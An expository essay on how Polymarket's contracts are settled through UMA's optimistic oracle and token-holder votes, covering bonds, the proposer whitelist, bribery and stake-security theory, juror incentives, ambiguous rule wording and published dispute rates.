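# Oracle disputes in decentralized prediction markets as tests of natural-language adjudication

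## How a bet written in words is settled

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Polymarket, a platform whose contracts run on the Polygon blockchain, issues two tokens for each question, a Yes and a No. Settlement is the final decision on the outcome and the resulting payout, in which Polymarket redeems each winning token for $1 and the losing tokens are worthless. Someone who buys Yes at 30 cents gains 70 cents if the event happens and loses the 30 cents if it does not, so people read the price as a rough probability.

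The resolution rules published with a market, rather than its title, determine how such a contract pays out. They define what counts as the event, the deadline, and the evidence to be used. For example, one Polymarket question in 2026 concerned a proposed one-time tax on Californian billionaires. According to the copy of its rules in Prediction Alpha Desk's *Research Queue*, the market pays Yes if the initiative is certified for the November 3, 2026 statewide ballot by 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on June 25. Certification means official approval by the California Secretary of State. The main evidence is information from the state government, with "a consensus of credible reporting" as the fallback.

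Some markets can be settled without anyone interpreting the question. In Polymarket's "up-down" markets, a trader bets on whether a price, such as that of bitcoin, will rise over a set period. Chainlink, a supplier of price data to blockchains, provides an average price at the start and another at the end, and a program compares the two, so the same observations always give the same result. The California question has no such procedure, and somebody has to read the words and find out what a government office did.

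The program that holds the money cannot determine the outcome of a bet by itself. A blockchain program runs on many computers, which must all reach the same result from data already on the chain, so it cannot look up newspapers or official websites. An oracle is the procedure that supplies the outcome to the program. Polymarket uses UMA, a protocol in which holders of a token, also called UMA, act as the judges of last resort. UMA runs an optimistic oracle, which accepts a proposed answer unless someone challenges it within a set time. According to UMA's *FAQs*, the system suits "intersubjective" facts, meaning matters that may not be purely objective but that informed observers can publicly check and widely agree on, such as whether a candidate said a certain word in a debate.

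### From proposal to payout

UMA explains that when a market opens, the oracle receives the rules as part of a request for an answer. Polymarket's yes/no questions allow four answers, which *Market Resolution* by 0xkowloon lists by code.

| Code | Answer | Effect on the market |
|---|---|---|
| p1 | No | Each No token pays $1 |
| p2 | Yes | Each Yes token pays $1 |
| p3 | Unknown, or 50-50 | Each token pays 50 cents |
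| p4 | Too early | No payout; the market stays open |

"Too early" means that someone proposed an outcome before the question could be answered. In UMA's example, someone proposes the Eagles as winners of the Super Bowl five minutes before the game ends. The proposal is wrong even if the Eagles go on to win, because there was no winner when it was submitted. Polymarket Guide, a third-party handbook, describes the answer as a provisional No, for cases where the event has not happened but the deadline has not passed.

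Suppose newspapers report in early June that the organisers of the California tax have gathered enough signatures. A proposer takes this for certification, selects Yes and posts a bond, typically $750, which the proposer loses if found wrong. If nobody objects, the proposer gets the bond back with a reward of $2, according to Polymarket Guide's *UMA Oracle*. If someone catches every mistake, a proposer with no other interest in the market has to be right about 99.7% of the time to break even (750 divided by 752). Proposers who hold winning tokens have another reason to propose, since it brings their payout closer.

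Anyone can then challenge the proposal by posting a bond equal to the proposer's $750, within a window that lasts two hours by default. A challenger who turns out to be right gets half of the proposer's bond, or $375, and one who turns out to be wrong loses $750. Considering the bonds alone, a challenge is worth making only if the challenger expects to win at least two times in three. But a trader with 20,000 No tokens, which will pay either $20,000 or nothing, can sensibly risk $750 on a one-in-twenty chance of winning if the tokens would otherwise be worthless.

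After the first challenge, UMA opens a second request with the same rules, and the market ignores the first from then on. This is meant to stop one careless proposer or challenger from holding up a payout for days. UMA's voters still eventually decide the first request, but their decision only determines who gets the first pair of bonds, as the security firm OpenZeppelin explained in a July 2026 audit of UMA's code. Any count of UMA votes as judgments on markets therefore has to exclude these votes.

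The market settles on the second proposal unless someone challenges that one too, in which case the question goes to a UMA vote, a ballot of token holders that UMA calls the Data Verification Mechanism. Before the vote, traders post evidence and argue for 24 to 48 hours in two channels of UMA's Discord chat server. In the California case, one side would point to the signatures and the news reports, and the other to the definition of certification. According to UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ*, voters should look first at the UMIP, a UMA governance document that sets out how to answer questions of that type, and then at the text attached to the question.

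Votes are weighted by the number of tokens each voter has staked, that is, locked up in the voting system. During the first 24 hours, each voter commits to a vote by submitting a hash, a string of characters computed from the vote that does not reveal it. During the next 24 hours, voters reveal their votes, and the program checks each against its hash. Because voters cannot see and copy each other's votes before committing, each must work out alone which answer the others will choose. Economists use the term Schelling point for the answer people pick when each tries to match the rest without communicating.

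For a vote to produce a result, at least 5 million UMA must be used to vote, and a single answer must receive 65% of all staked UMA. Because the second threshold is a share of the stake rather than of the votes cast, not voting makes it harder for any answer to win. If 20 million UMA are staked, for instance, the winning answer needs 13 million regardless of turnout. UMA raised this second threshold in May 2025; until then, a simple majority was enough. A vote that misses either threshold "rolls" into the next round, and after four rolls it can be deleted, a rule that UMA's *DVM 2.0* documentation explains as a defence against spam.

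Voters who choose a losing answer or do not vote lose 0.1% of their stake each time, a penalty called slashing. The forfeited tokens go to the voters who chose the winning answer, in proportion to their stake. If 16 million of 20 million staked tokens back the winner, the other 4 million lose 4,000 UMA in total. A winning voter with 10,000 tokens then gains 2.5 UMA, and a losing voter with the same stake loses 10. These sums are small beside the ordinary reward for staking, which UMA puts at roughly 17% a year. UMA counts a vote as correct only if it matches the final result, and it set the penalty so that, at the expected number of votes, slashing would cancel the staking reward of someone who never votes correctly.

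The market then pays out. Polymarket says an unchallenged market usually takes about two hours to settle and a disputed one takes four to six days, though a vote that rolls takes longer. If the voters in the California case decide that the proposal came too early, nobody is paid yet. UMA creates another request, the market stays open, and everyone waits for the Secretary of State. OpenZeppelin noted that the code doesn't limit how often this can happen.

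Polymarket can also add to the rules during trading by posting clarifications, which it labels "additional context". These are not allowed to change the fundamental intent of the question, and UMA's voters are supposed to consider them.

### Who may propose, and who can change the terms

Proposing stopped being open to anyone for most Polymarket markets in 2025, though Polymarket's documentation still describes it that way. In July, *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025) proposed a new version of the oracle, the Managed Optimistic Oracle, built for a single client. It gave that client direct control over settings it could previously change only through its own contracts, and the token holders approved the proposal. In August, the news site The Block reported in *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025) that only addresses on an approved list would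 be able to propose outcomes for Polymarket.

UMA argued at the time that listed proposers had been significantly more accurate than others, and that fewer bad proposals would mean fewer delays. To join the list, an address then needed 20 proposals in three months with over 95% accuracy. UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist* policy now requires only five proposals in six months, with the same accuracy, and a monthly update adds and removes addresses. Newcomers can build a record on markets that do not use the list. According to UMA, Polymarket controls whether a given market uses it, and Polymarket Guide's *Whitelist* page describes most markets as closed to unlisted proposers. Anyone can still challenge a proposal. Risk Labs, the organisation behind UMA's development, maintains the list and may depart from the published criteria at its discretion.

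Control of the list is one of several powers that the managed version gives administrators. OpenZeppelin (2025) described three levels of administrator in its first audit. The holder of the top role can replace the oracle's code, which under Poettcker's proposal requires both Polymarket and Risk Labs to sign. The holder of the next role sets the default list of proposers and the limits on bonds and windows. Request managers, at the lowest level, can set the bond, window and list of proposers for an individual market. The changes OpenZeppelin reviewed in July 2026 added a reversible pause, which stops a request before anyone has made a proposal.

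The length of the two-hour window now varies as well. Risk Labs runs an automated review of proposals, and flagged proposals stay open to challenge for longer, with no fixed limit, until its review team ends the extension. A routine sports result may need only 15 minutes, while a contentious question about geopolitics can stay open well past two hours. Polymarket now marks such cases as under "extended review" in its data feed and gives no estimate of when they will settle. After any window expires, an authorised account, the resolver, still has to trigger settlement.

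By late November 2026 Polymarket also had a second set of contracts, Protocol V2, in place alongside the older ones. V2 mainly changes who runs settlement. The older system linked each market to the oracle through an adapter, which V2 replaces with a program that UMA owns. Polymarket registers a market's rules there, and operators on UMA's side then open the request and choose its reward, bond and window. Another contract, the OracleAggregator, returns the answer to the part of Polymarket's system that holds the market. Traders see the same order of steps as before, including a fresh request after the first challenge.

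In V2, the registered rules can be up to 8,139 bytes long, or roughly 1,300 words of English, and nobody can edit them through the update function. Clarifications go into a separate list that only grows, so a later reader can see the original rules and what Polymarket added. A Polymarket administrator or arbitrator can also override the usual process by entering a result directly, which OpenZeppelin describes as a backstop for requests that get stuck.

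The token vote is therefore subject to operators who hold powers written into the code. OpenZeppelin assumed that all these operators are honest and competent, and did not examine misconduct by them, so its audits are good evidence about the code but not about how fairly anyone uses those powers.

### Why the disputes test the reading of written rules

In December 2025 UMA's voters took up a market in which traders had bet more than $59 million on whether Polymarket would launch its American platform before the end of the year. The company had opened the platform to a small group of testers in November. The traders disagreed over whether that met the criteria for going "live", according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025). Somebody had to decide what "live" covered, because more evidence about the launch would not have settled the dispute.

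Lawyers face the same problem in statutes and contracts, but in these markets it arises under unusually clean conditions. Polymarket publishes the rules before the outcome is known, so their author cannot tailor them to it, and later additions are kept separate from the original text. Traders also have a financial incentive to contest the wording. A trader on the losing side who finds a second meaning in the text may recover the whole position for the price of a bond, and traders on the other side have equal reason to defend the first meaning. Most of this process is public, including the rules, proposals, challenges, clarifications, much of the argument on Discord and, after the reveal, the votes. But the votes come without reasons, so readers must often infer what the voters took the words to mean.

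People choose which markets to challenge with their own positions in mind, so the disputes are not a random sample of texts. A badly written rule can go unchallenged because events never expose its flaw, or because too little money depends on it to justify a $750 bond. Someone with a large losing position and little to lose by trying may challenge a market even when its rule is clear. UMA also acknowledges that many challenges arise simply because a proposal came too early, not because of what the rule means. The share of disputed markets that ended badly therefore cannot be used to estimate how often written rules fail in general. Comparisons over time also need care, because the approved list of August 2025 was meant to screen out inaccurate proposers. A fall in challenges after that date could come from better proposals without any improvement in the rules.

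## What theory says about paying judges to agree

UMA's voters earn money by choosing the winning answer, whether or not it is true. In *SchellingCoin* (2014), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave the basic argument that such payments should still produce true answers. He built on the idea of Schelling points, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. In his example, two prisoners in separate rooms receive the same list of eight numbers and go free only if they pick the same one. Random picks would match one time in eight. But the list contains 100000 alongside numbers such as 14237 and 81259, and Buterin expected most people to choose 100000 because they would expect the other prisoner to choose it too.

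Buterin's proposed system would find facts, such as the price of ether in dollars, by paying participants whose answers are close to everyone else's. As in a UMA vote, participants commit to an answer in secret and reveal it afterwards. The program then sorts the answers and pays everyone between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Strangers who cannot confer have no obvious number to agree on except the real one, so each expects the others to report it. Buterin compared this to detectives questioning suspects separately, since the suspects' stories are much more likely to match if they are true.

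Paul Sztorc's Truthcoin, a prediction market design from the same year, also relied on voters and took money from those in the minority. In *SoK*, Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025) found that early systems such as Augur closely resembled Truthcoin. Polymarket also uses voting with penalties, through UMA, but only for disputed outcomes.

Suppose voters must decide whether a parliament passed a bill, the true answer is No, and each voter in the majority earns $10.

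| | You vote No (true) | You vote Yes (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Most others vote No | $10 | $0 |
| Most others vote Yes | $0 | $10 |

You do best by voting the way you expect the others to vote, even if that means voting Yes when you know the bill failed. Everyone voting No and everyone voting Yes are both Nash equilibria, meaning that nobody can gain by changing their vote alone. The payments are the same whether the majority is right or wrong, so the argument depends entirely on voters expecting each other to be truthful.

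Buterin recognised that this expectation could fail. Anyone with more than half the votes can dictate the answer, and he thought a group with 49% could probably do so by announcing its vote in advance, since others would follow for fear of being left in the minority. He doubted that a group with 1% could manage it, and did not know what share in between would be enough. He also worried that voters with bets riding on the answer might report one slightly skewed in their own favour. One remedy was to define the question very precisely, for instance as the last asking price on a named exchange at a stated second, but everyone then depends on that exchange.

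### Buying a wrong answer for nothing

In January 2015 the researcher Andrew Miller found a more serious problem, which Buterin (2015) described in *The P + epsilon Attack*. P is the normal reward and epsilon is a small extra amount. An attacker who wants the false answer promises to pay P plus epsilon to anyone who votes for it and ends up in the minority. If the false answer wins, the attacker pays nothing. With a reward of $10 and an extra $1, the table becomes:

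| | You vote No (true) | You vote Yes (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Most others vote No | $10 | $11 |
| Most others vote Yes | $0 | $10 |

Voting Yes now pays more whatever the others do. Even a voter who is sure the attack will fail earns $11 instead of $10 by supporting it. If everyone reasons this way, Yes wins unanimously, every voter earns the normal reward, and the attacker pays nothing.

The attacker's promise must be credible, and the attacker can make it so by locking the funds in a blockchain program. With 101 voters, at most 50 can end up in a losing Yes minority, so $550 covers the worst case. Keeping votes secret during the ballot does not prevent the attack, because the attacker pays only after the votes are revealed and can then see who qualifies.

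Buterin considered several defences. One was to let each round of voters decide who should be rewarded in the round before, so that an attacker would have to corrupt every later round as well. (Kleros, a blockchain arbitration service, uses appeals in a similar way.) But if voters expect the attacker to win some future round, they have reason to cooperate with the attacker in every earlier one. Another defence was for voters to coordinate against the attacker, with 51% voting truthfully and 49% collecting the bribe. This fails because each truthful voter would earn more by joining the 49%.

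Sztorc's remedy was to require large deposits. The closer the vote, the more of their deposits the minority would lose, up to the whole amount at an almost even split. If each voter in the example had deposited $1,000, the attacker would have to set aside more than $50,000 instead of $550. A successful attack would still cost nothing, but fewer people could afford to make the promise. Truthcoin also gave voters a reason to betray a conspiracy, so attackers could never be sure how many votes they controlled. Kauri's *On Oracles and Schelling Points* explains that a truthful voter earns most when the majority is narrow, and so profits from pretending to join the attackers and then voting honestly.

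A few weeks later, *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (Buterin, 2015) proposed bringing in judges from outside the vote. Anyone who thought an answer was wrong could put down a deposit of 50 times the normal reward and split the system into two copies, one for each answer and each with its own token. Users would then choose which copy to keep using. If the reward is $10 and most voters have lied, a truthful voter who puts down the deposit gains $550 on the truthful copy, while each liar loses $100 there. Truthful voting is then the only equilibrium, provided that users abandon the false copy, an assumption Buterin called "maximally generous". Augur adopted this kind of split, called a fork, as its last resort, but it works only if users can recognise the right answer for themselves.

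All of this analysis assumes that voters care only about money. Buterin pointed out that the same attack should work on Bitcoin's method of agreeing on transactions, which has survived anyway, perhaps because participants are altruistic enough that attackers cannot be sure of succeeding. The attack therefore shows that payments alone do not guarantee truthful votes, but real voters might still refuse the bribe.

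### How much stake would make an attack unprofitable

An oracle has to make lying cost voters more than it earns them, and reward honest work enough to justify the effort. *Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles* (2019) sets out both requirements for systems in which people stake tokens on an answer. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) develops them into a full protocol for prediction markets and tests it on data from Polymarket and UMA.

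They had in mind an attacker who waits until the outcome is clear, when the losing tokens cost almost nothing. The attacker buys these tokens and then pushes the vote the wrong way, so that each pays out in full. Let π be the most that anyone could gain from a wrong settlement, which they estimate from the market's open interest, the value of the positions still held. Let W be the stake that voters commit to the market, and α the share of it that decides the vote. The market is secure if

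α × W ≥ π

because the stake needed to control the vote is then worth at least as much as the gain, and the protocol can take all of it from anyone who votes wrongly. If the possible gain is $6.5 million and α is 0.65, as at UMA, the market needs $10 million of stake. With only $8 million, an attacker could control the vote with $5.2 million, lose all of it, and still come out $1.3 million ahead.

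The calculation gets harder when the same stake backs several markets. Suppose $10 million backs two markets, each with $6.5 million to gain. Each market passes the test alone. But a group holding $6.5 million of the stake could swing both votes and gain $13 million but lose only $6.5 million, because it can lose the same tokens only once. Liu and colleagues therefore divide each market's requirement among its voters in proportion to their votes. A voter who supplies a quarter of the votes in a market that needs $10 million carries a load of $2.5 million, and no voter's total load may exceed their stake. Together, the two markets in the example would need $20 million. In their data, 324 of the 401 UMA voting batches contained more than one market.

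Someone must also decide which votes were wrong. In this protocol the vote settles the market at once, but the stake behind the winning answer stays locked for a further period (48 hours in the simulations). During that time, anyone can post a bond to appeal to a more trusted reviewer. The reviewer cannot reverse the payout, but can take the stake of those who voted wrongly and use it to compensate the traders who lost. The protocol's security therefore depends on the reviewer, since the proof assumes that somebody appeals every manipulated result and that the reviewer always judges correctly.

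To attract enough voters, the protocol offers a fixed sum for each market, which participants share in proportion to their stake. Liu and colleagues used simulations to estimate how large this sum would have to be for 3,029 Polymarket markets that traders had challenged before June 2026, taking the stakes from UMA's records. Nobody knows what it costs a voter to check an outcome, so they tried averages of $0.20 for a check with AI help, $1 for about five minutes of human work, and $4 for about twenty. Of the markets that had enough stake, 99% needed a reward of at most about $20, $120 and $480 respectively. All three figures are below the $750 bond that the losing side of a challenge forfeits.

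In another 24 markets, the possible gain exceeded what UMA's entire stake could cover. The problem has grown since 2025 as the dollar value of the stake has fallen. On some dates in the data, the stake could not have covered the possible gain in a market with $5 million of open interest.

The rewards are low partly because the cheapest way to reach the required stake is often to recruit one or a few very large holders. This carries its own risks, since the protocol can end up paying for a small panel of wealthy judges. The model also assumes that every participant checks the evidence and learns the right answer, which leaves out voters who copy somebody else.

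### What UMA's voters stand to lose

UMA's penalty is far smaller than the full loss of stake in the protocol of Liu and colleagues. Suppose that 20 million UMA are staked, worth $10.2 million at the price of 51 cents that Devor (2026) reported in *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*. Voters holding 13 million of those tokens, worth $6.6 million, can decide any market. If they forced through a wrong answer, a reviewer under Liu and colleagues' protocol could take their whole stake. UMA treats the winning answer as correct, so it would take nothing from them. It would instead take 0.1% of the 7 million tokens held by honest voters and give the attackers about $3,600.

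The small penalty also makes individual votes cheap to buy. A voter with 10,000 UMA who ends up in the minority loses 10 UMA and misses out on at most 5.4 UMA from other voters' penalties, a total of less than $8. In Buterin's model, a promise of $8, payable only if the attack fails, would be enough to buy that vote.

UMA argues that the value of its token is the real deterrent. In its older documentation, UMA compares the cost of corruption with the profit from it. The cost is the price of 51% of all tokens, and the profit is the most that an attacker with full control could extract from every contract that relies on the oracle. UMA promised to keep the cost above the profit by using fees to buy and destroy tokens, which should raise the price of the rest. Staff did this by hand, and somebody had to know the possible profit at all times.

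UMA's developers used the same reasoning when OpenZeppelin (2023) pointed out that changing one setting could retroactively reduce a reward. They declined to fix it, arguing that if voters used the setting to take a challenger's bond, the damage to UMA's reputation "would destroy the project" and cost more than the bond was worth. A contributor to the forum thread *A not-quite-cryptoeconomic decentralized oracle* likewise argued that the market value of the entire protocol is at stake. That value was about $46 million in May 2026, according to Devor, after the token fell 98% from its peak.

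This reply has some force against a large holder, who would bear much of the loss from any collapse, but much less against bribery. Someone with 10,000 tokens would lose about $5,100 if UMA became worthless, but their single vote hardly affects whether that happens, whereas the bribe depends directly on that vote. Liu and colleagues add that a fall in the token's price is unrelated to the gain from a particular market and does not compensate the traders who lost.

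A vote in March 2025 shows how the size of a stake can overstate the cost of an attack. Polymarket had asked whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. Yes won, although there was no qualifying agreement and Polymarket's own clarification went against it. The news report *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* put the cost of one large voter's tokens at over $2 million, while the market's biggest winner made about $55,000. But the winning voters kept their tokens, and the price would have had to fall by nearly 3% for a $2 million holding to lose $55,000.

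UMA's *The Economics of Truth* (2025) reports that 98.6% of requests settled without a dispute. Proposers may be taking care not to lose their bonds, but the figure is not evidence that voters are honest, because voters decide only disputed requests.

### Paying jurors to look at the evidence

Even unbribed voters may not read the rules. Caragiannis and Schwartzbach (2022), in *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors*, analysed jurors who do not care which side wins and want only to be paid for as little work as possible. A flat fee fails because such jurors can collect it and vote at random, so the payment must depend on how many others voted the same way.

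In the model, each juror chooses how much effort to spend, and effort costs money. A well-informed juror has a 50% chance of identifying the right answer with no effort. That chance rises towards 100% with more effort, though each extra unit helps less than the last. For a misinformed juror, more effort makes the right answer less likely. Jurors don't know which kind they are, but they can compare their own opinions on earlier cases with the verdicts. A juror who usually disagreed with past verdicts will vote against their own opinion.

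A juror puts in effort only if the expected difference in pay between the two votes is large enough. With the accuracy curve that Caragiannis and Schwartzbach used in their simulations, the difference has to exceed twice the cost of one unit of effort. Above this point, a well-informed juror who chooses the best level of effort is right with probability 1 − 1/Q, where Q is the difference in pay divided by the cost of one unit of effort. Accuracy is 67% when Q is 3 and 90% when Q is 10.

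Caragiannis and Schwartzbach also showed how to compute the cheapest payments under which a chosen share of jurors, say 75%, would vote for the truth. But no payment rule of this type can guarantee that result. If nobody makes an effort, every vote is a coin toss, and no juror can gain by being the only one to try. And for every equilibrium in which jurors usually vote for the truth, there is another in which they work just as hard but all vote the opposite way. They are no worse off in that equilibrium, since they still agree with one another.

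Simulations with 100 jurors suggested when the good equilibrium might prevail. Each juror started with some effort and an honest vote, then responded over 50 rounds to how the others had voted. When the reward for being in the majority was below about 2.5 units, the results were close to random. Raising the reward above that level improved the verdicts only if most jurors were well informed, in which case the majority usually found the truth. If most were misinformed, the majority usually got it wrong. Voting also stayed random if jurors started with too little effort. Some of the cheapest payments also failed, because jurors gradually stopped making an effort when the votes were close.

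UMA's payments look too small to get small holders to check disputes themselves. Someone with 1,000 UMA gains at most about 79 cents by voting with the winners instead of the losers, less than the $1 cost that Liu and colleagues assume for a five-minute check. It makes more sense for such a voter to copy someone who has read the rules, or someone whose vote others are likely to follow.

### When the text has two fair readings

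These models all depend on the question having a correct answer. Many disputes fit this assumption: Liu and colleagues found that just over half of past UMA votes ended with the answer "too early". But they accept that their guarantee does not cover rules that are incomplete or open to several interpretations, or evidence that does not point to a single outcome. Their examples are whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had worn a "suit", and whether a bitcoin sale made before the deadline counted if it became public afterwards. In such cases, no reviewer can punish voters for departing from the correct answer, because the correct answer is what is in dispute. Liu and colleagues recommend clearer wording, named sources, cut-off times, rules for unusual cases and prompt clarifications, but leave others to design them.

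The payments give voters the same incentive to agree when the dispute is over how to read a question rather than over what is true. If "true" and "false" in the voter's table are replaced with "reading A" and "reading B", every number stays the same. Voters may therefore agree overwhelmingly, but their agreement is no evidence that they chose the better reading. Ambiguity also weakens the other safeguards. Users cannot easily tell which copy of a forked system to keep, and the token's price may not fall if the public considers the result a defensible interpretation. An attacker should therefore prefer markets with ambiguous rules, where a bought vote can pass for an honest one.

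When the text doesn't settle which reading is right, voters need another way to predict how others will vote, such as past decisions. After a dispute over a NASCAR race, Polymarket suggested to UMA that precedents should be avoided, according to Polymarket Guide's *Polymarket's Response*. Two days later, it said it hoped the community would find a Schelling point for fair precedents. Voters can also use a passing remark to predict the outcome. Polymarket Guide's *Accusations from the "Yes" Side* recounts that UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, said during a dispute about Berlin that there was no precedent for a 50-50 result, and people cited this again in a later dispute about NATO. Critics objected that he should not be influencing votes at all. Following precedent makes verdicts easier to predict, but it also preserves early mistakes, because voters who disagree with a past decision still lose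 money if they act on their own view.

Voters can also look to the platform to predict how others will vote. During the dispute over the company Strategy's bitcoin sale, a trader who said he had lost $500,000 argued that voters were "forced to ratify" Polymarket's position even if they found it ridiculous, The Block reported. He had an interest in saying so, but UMA does tell voters to consider Polymarket's clarifications, and each voter knows that the others have read them. According to the handbook, some voters in the NATO dispute argued for voting honestly whatever the penalty, while others argued for following the clarifications.

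The largest holders also give a strong signal because, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation cited by The Defiant, the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputes. The ballot is secret, but holders can announce their votes on Discord.

Two of these signals conflicted in a $12 million market on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026. Trump had told reporters that he had spoken to Xi about the war with Iran, but Chinese state media never confirmed a conversation that month. On March 29 the price of Yes rose as high as 96.5 cents although there was no fresh news, apparently because a voter with roughly 10% of the votes had announced support for Yes. Polymarket then stated that there was no consensus of credible reporting that the two had spoken. Devor found that dozens of voters switched, and the market settled as No.

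Some voters may have found Polymarket's reasoning convincing, while others may only have expected everyone else to follow it, and we can't tell which from their votes. Voters don't always side with the platform. Those in the Ukraine market had rejected its clarification a year earlier.

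## How often contracts are disputed, and which ones

Votes like the one on Trump and Xi are rare. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) covers nearly every settled Polymarket market that opened between January 2023 and May 2026, 802,863 in all. For 529,408 of them, Polymarket's data include a log of proposals and challenges. Traders challenged 1,634 of these (0.31%). The remaining markets, mostly older ones, have no log, so it is unclear whether anyone challenged them.

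Disputed markets are much larger than average. They carried 5.8% of all the money traded in the sample, or about $2.4 million each, while the average for all markets was about $84,000 and the median was $3,542. This is probably partly because traders have more reason to risk a $750 bond when a lot of money depends on the answer. But some of the extra volume results from the dispute itself. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy*, found that trading usually resumed about an hour after the first challenge and peaked about six hours after that.

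A market can also settle wrongly without anyone challenging it. Nearly a third of the markets in the sample never reached $1,000 in trading, so few people had much reason to check the proposed answer within two hours. If just one unchallenged market in 1,000 settled wrongly, that would make about 530 wrong settlements, a third as many as there were disputes, and none of them would show up in the dispute rate. Estimating the real number would require checking a random sample of unchallenged markets, which neither Mahrous and Di Pietro nor Jia and colleagues did.

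Some losses give traders no misreading to dispute because the settlement followed the rules. Researchers at Stanford University and Singapore Management University examined about 16,000 of Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin markets, according to CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026). They found bursts of buying or selling on the exchange Binance in the last seconds before settlement, and estimated that this moved $1.28 million from ordinary traders to more sophisticated ones. Under the rules, settlement depended only on the price, however it had been reached.

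### Why the published rates differ

Published dispute rates range from 0.2% to 2%. In 2025 UMA reported that 98% of all answers submitted to its oracle went unchallenged, and it later gave a dispute rate of about 1.3%. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) uses a figure of about 1.5%. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports 558 disputed markets among the 140,582 that Polymarket listed in October 2025, or about 0.4%.

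| Source | Disputes counted | Out of | Period | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kota | Not given | UMA proposals | Not given | About 1.5% |
| UMA | Not given | Proposals from all users of the oracle | 2025 | About 1.3% |
| Wen and colleagues | 558 markets | 140,582 listed markets | To October 2025 | 0.40% |
| Mahrous and Di Pietro | 1,634 markets | 529,408 settled markets with a log | January 2023 to May 2026 | 0.31% |
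| Jia and colleagues | 4,334 challenges | 2,123,464 proposals | To September 1, 2026 | 0.20% |

These rates measure different things. Jia and colleagues counted challenges, so a market that traders challenged twice appears twice, while Wen and colleagues and Mahrous and Di Pietro counted each market once. Wen and colleagues also divided by every listed market, which treats older markets without a log as undisputed and probably makes their rate too low. UMA's figures cover everyone who uses its oracle, not just Polymarket.

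Most of the gap between UMA's rates and the others probably comes from timing. UMA published its figures before most of Polymarket's growth, and 74% of the markets in Mahrous and Di Pietro's sample opened in 2026. The mix of markets changed too. According to ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), the number of new political markets rose by 132% in 2025, while new sports markets rose by 1,359% and new crypto markets by 9,994%.

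Growth like this can lower the overall rate even if no type of market becomes less prone to disputes. Mahrous and Di Pietro found dispute rates of 1% for markets on what politicians will say and 0.12% for markets on the total score in sports matches. At those rates, a platform with 1,000 markets of each kind would have an overall rate of 0.56%. If the two groups then grew as fast as political and sports markets did in 2025, the overall rate would fall to 0.24%.

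Markets that rely on an official sports result lower the average dispute rate in Mahrous and Di Pietro's sample. Without them, the overall rate would be about 0.41% instead of 0.31%. Crypto markets that run for 15 minutes make up 43% of the sample, but they don't lower the average, since traders challenged 0.40% of those with a log.

Short crypto markets can lower the dispute rate when it is calculated over all settled markets. When a program settles a market directly from a price feed, there is no UMA proposal for a trader to challenge, but the market still counts toward the total. Jia and colleagues found about 3.08 million settled markets but only 2.12 million UMA settlements. Dividing the 4,334 challenges they found by the larger number gives a rate of 0.14%.

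The number of disputes has grown even though the rate has fallen. Osipovich and Kessler (2026) reported in *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* that more than 1,150 Polymarket bets had led to disputes in 2026 by mid-May. That was already more than in all of 2025, according to Chepkova's *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (2026). Mahrous and Di Pietro's sample contains about 597,000 markets that opened in 2026, which suggests a rate of roughly 0.2% for the year, although the two counts do not cover exactly the same markets.

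Monthly figures also depend on what is counted. Bloomberg counted 230 disputed contracts that settled in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier, according to Outlook Money's *How nine crypto wallets influence billion dollar Polymarket disputes*. Devor reports 354 UMA votes for March, but a single market can lead to more than one vote.

### What the votes decided

Liu and colleagues sorted 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026 by result. Of these, 1,792 (53.93%) ended as "too early", 24.77% as Yes, 19.26% as No, and 2.05% as "unknown". Liu and colleagues treat "too early" votes as benign, and better drafting would not stop someone from proposing a Super Bowl winner too soon. UMA says over 80% of disputes are about timing, but its figure covers all users of the oracle, and the company has an interest in presenting disputes as routine.

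Many disputes therefore have causes other than unclear language, but we can't work out from the results alone how many are about language. In the Californian tax example, a voter who answers "too early" has also decided that gathering enough signatures does not amount to certification, while a vote that ends in Yes or No may concern a clear rule. Even "unknown" is a poor sign of ambiguity, because some rules prescribe an even split, for instance if a match is cancelled. Mahrous and Di Pietro found 3,491 markets that settled as something other than a plain Yes or No, such as 50-50. Only 68 votes ended as "unknown", so most of those settlements probably never needed a vote.

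The count may also overstate how often markets ended with "too early", because Liu and colleagues did not separate the votes on first requests, which decide only who gets the bonds. If hasty proposals are more common in the first round, as seems likely, "too early" won a smaller share of the votes that mattered to traders than of all the votes counted.

### Which markets attract challenges

The dispute rate varies widely with the source a market relies on for its answer. Mahrous and Di Pietro used a program to sort markets by the source named in each market's text.

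| Source of the answer | Markets with a log | Dispute rate |
|---|---|---|
| On-chain price feed | 3,907 | 0.08% |
| Sports official | 212,163 | 0.15% |
| Financial data feed | 13,128 | 0.26% |
| The market's description alone | 126,708 | 0.66% |
| No identifiable source | 12,746 | 1.01% |
| Entertainment reference, such as a box-office tracker | 475 | 3.79% |

The dispute rate is highest for entertainment, at nearly fifty times the rate for price feeds, which is the lowest. Both rates are based on very few disputes, 18 over entertainment and about three over price feeds, and the rates in between are more reliable. Markets that rely on their description alone make up 24% of markets with a log but account for about half of the disputes.

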